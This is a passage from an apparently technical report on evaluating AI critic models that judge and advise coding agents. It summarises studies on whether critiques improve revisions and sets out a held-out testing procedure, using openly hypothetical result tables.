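In the first column, 0 means no better than the default answer and 1 means a perfect choice. The second column divides the score after revision by the score of the better of the simpler procedures, so anything below 1 is a loss. None of the six judges that could write critiques scored above 1. Themis came closest (0.996 before rounding), but mainly because it chose answers so badly that it only had to match the default. SFR-Judge 70B was good at choosing answers, but its critiques did not improve the results further.

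Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions to find out why. Some critiques praised wrong solutions for being easy to follow. Others criticized minor style issues in correct solutions, which sometimes led the solution's author to change a right answer to a wrong one. The judges also did poorly at guiding a search through unfinished answers, where a 7-billion-parameter model built to score individual steps beat all ten judges.

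*RefCritic* (2025) reports the same split within single critics. Supervised fine-tuning made their verdicts more accurate, but their critiques often restated the problem or gave vague suggestions, and the revised answers were little better. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports an exception on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Its judge's critiques improved the answers of every model tested, while another trained judge's critiques often made answers worse.

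How much a critique helps also depends on the author model. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that, on writing tasks, a judge rated critiques from larger prompted critics more highly, but those critiques didn't reliably help a given author more. Larger authors gained more from identical critiques. Upgrading the author agent could therefore make an old critic's advice more useful, even as the remaining faults become harder for that critic to find.

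Yang and colleagues suggest measuring separately whether the reviewer detects the fault, whether the solver's next answer uses the criticism, and whether the change repairs the fault. In their tests, requiring the solver to acknowledge the criticism didn't help, but another change to how it received the criticism recovered part of the loss. If a critic detects faults but the solver doesn't use its criticism, the team should change the pipeline before retraining the critic.

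### A test to run before relying on a critic

Before training, the team should set aside two or three whole projects as test data, along with some issues from every other project, and keep all patches for a held-out issue out of the training data. When a new author agent arrives, the team should run it on the same held-out issues, so that differences between the issues don't distort the comparison. If the pipeline needs a new format, the critic should judge the same patches in that format too.

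The base model, before critic training, and the best frontier model the team could realistically use should also judge every patch from the same evidence. The results below are invented, for a critic trained on agent A's patches. Each test set has 400 good patches and 400 bad ones, and the figures are balanced accuracy.

| Test set | Trained critic | Untrained base | Prompted frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
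| Agent A, familiar projects | 80% | 62% | 74% |
| Agent A, new projects | 78% | 61% | 73% |
| Agent B, familiar projects | 69% | 57% | 72% |

With sets of this size, a drop of up to about 4 points could be chance, so 5 points is a reasonable trigger for retraining. On new projects, the critic lost 2 points and kept a clear lead, so it passes. With agent B, it lost 11 points and went from 6 points ahead of the frontier model to 3 points behind. The team should use the frontier model to review agent B's work until a retrained critic does better.

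The untrained base model lost 5 points on agent B's patches, which suggests that they are harder to judge. Retraining could still help, as it did for Singh and colleagues' judges, whose untrained models had lost as much. Their results also favour retraining from scratch over a short update. The team then needs new held-out issues to replace those whose patches it has moved into the training data.

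If the critic will also advise the agent, the team has to test the agent's revisions. In another hypothetical test, agent A gets a second try at 100 bad patches and 100 good ones.

| Second try | Bad patches fixed | Good patches broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| With the trained critic | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| With the prompted frontier model | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Retrying with the critic's advice fixed more patches than retrying without it, but also broke so many more that the net result was worse. The team could keep this critic as a gate for agent A and use the frontier model for advice. The mix of good and bad patches should match the pipeline's.

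A team can also split the cases between two reviewers. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the half of the cases where a trained judge was least confident. With JudgeLM as the trained judge, this raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 reached when it judged every case. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) applies a similar rule to a critic that predicts whether an idea will improve a machine-learning program. The critic gives 16 verdicts on each idea, and the pipeline accepts the majority verdict if at most three disagree with the majority. Otherwise, it runs the experiment.

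Such rules can fail when a critic is confidently wrong about a new agent's work. The team should therefore run real tests on a random sample of the confident verdicts each month and repeat the full comparison whenever it changes the author agent.
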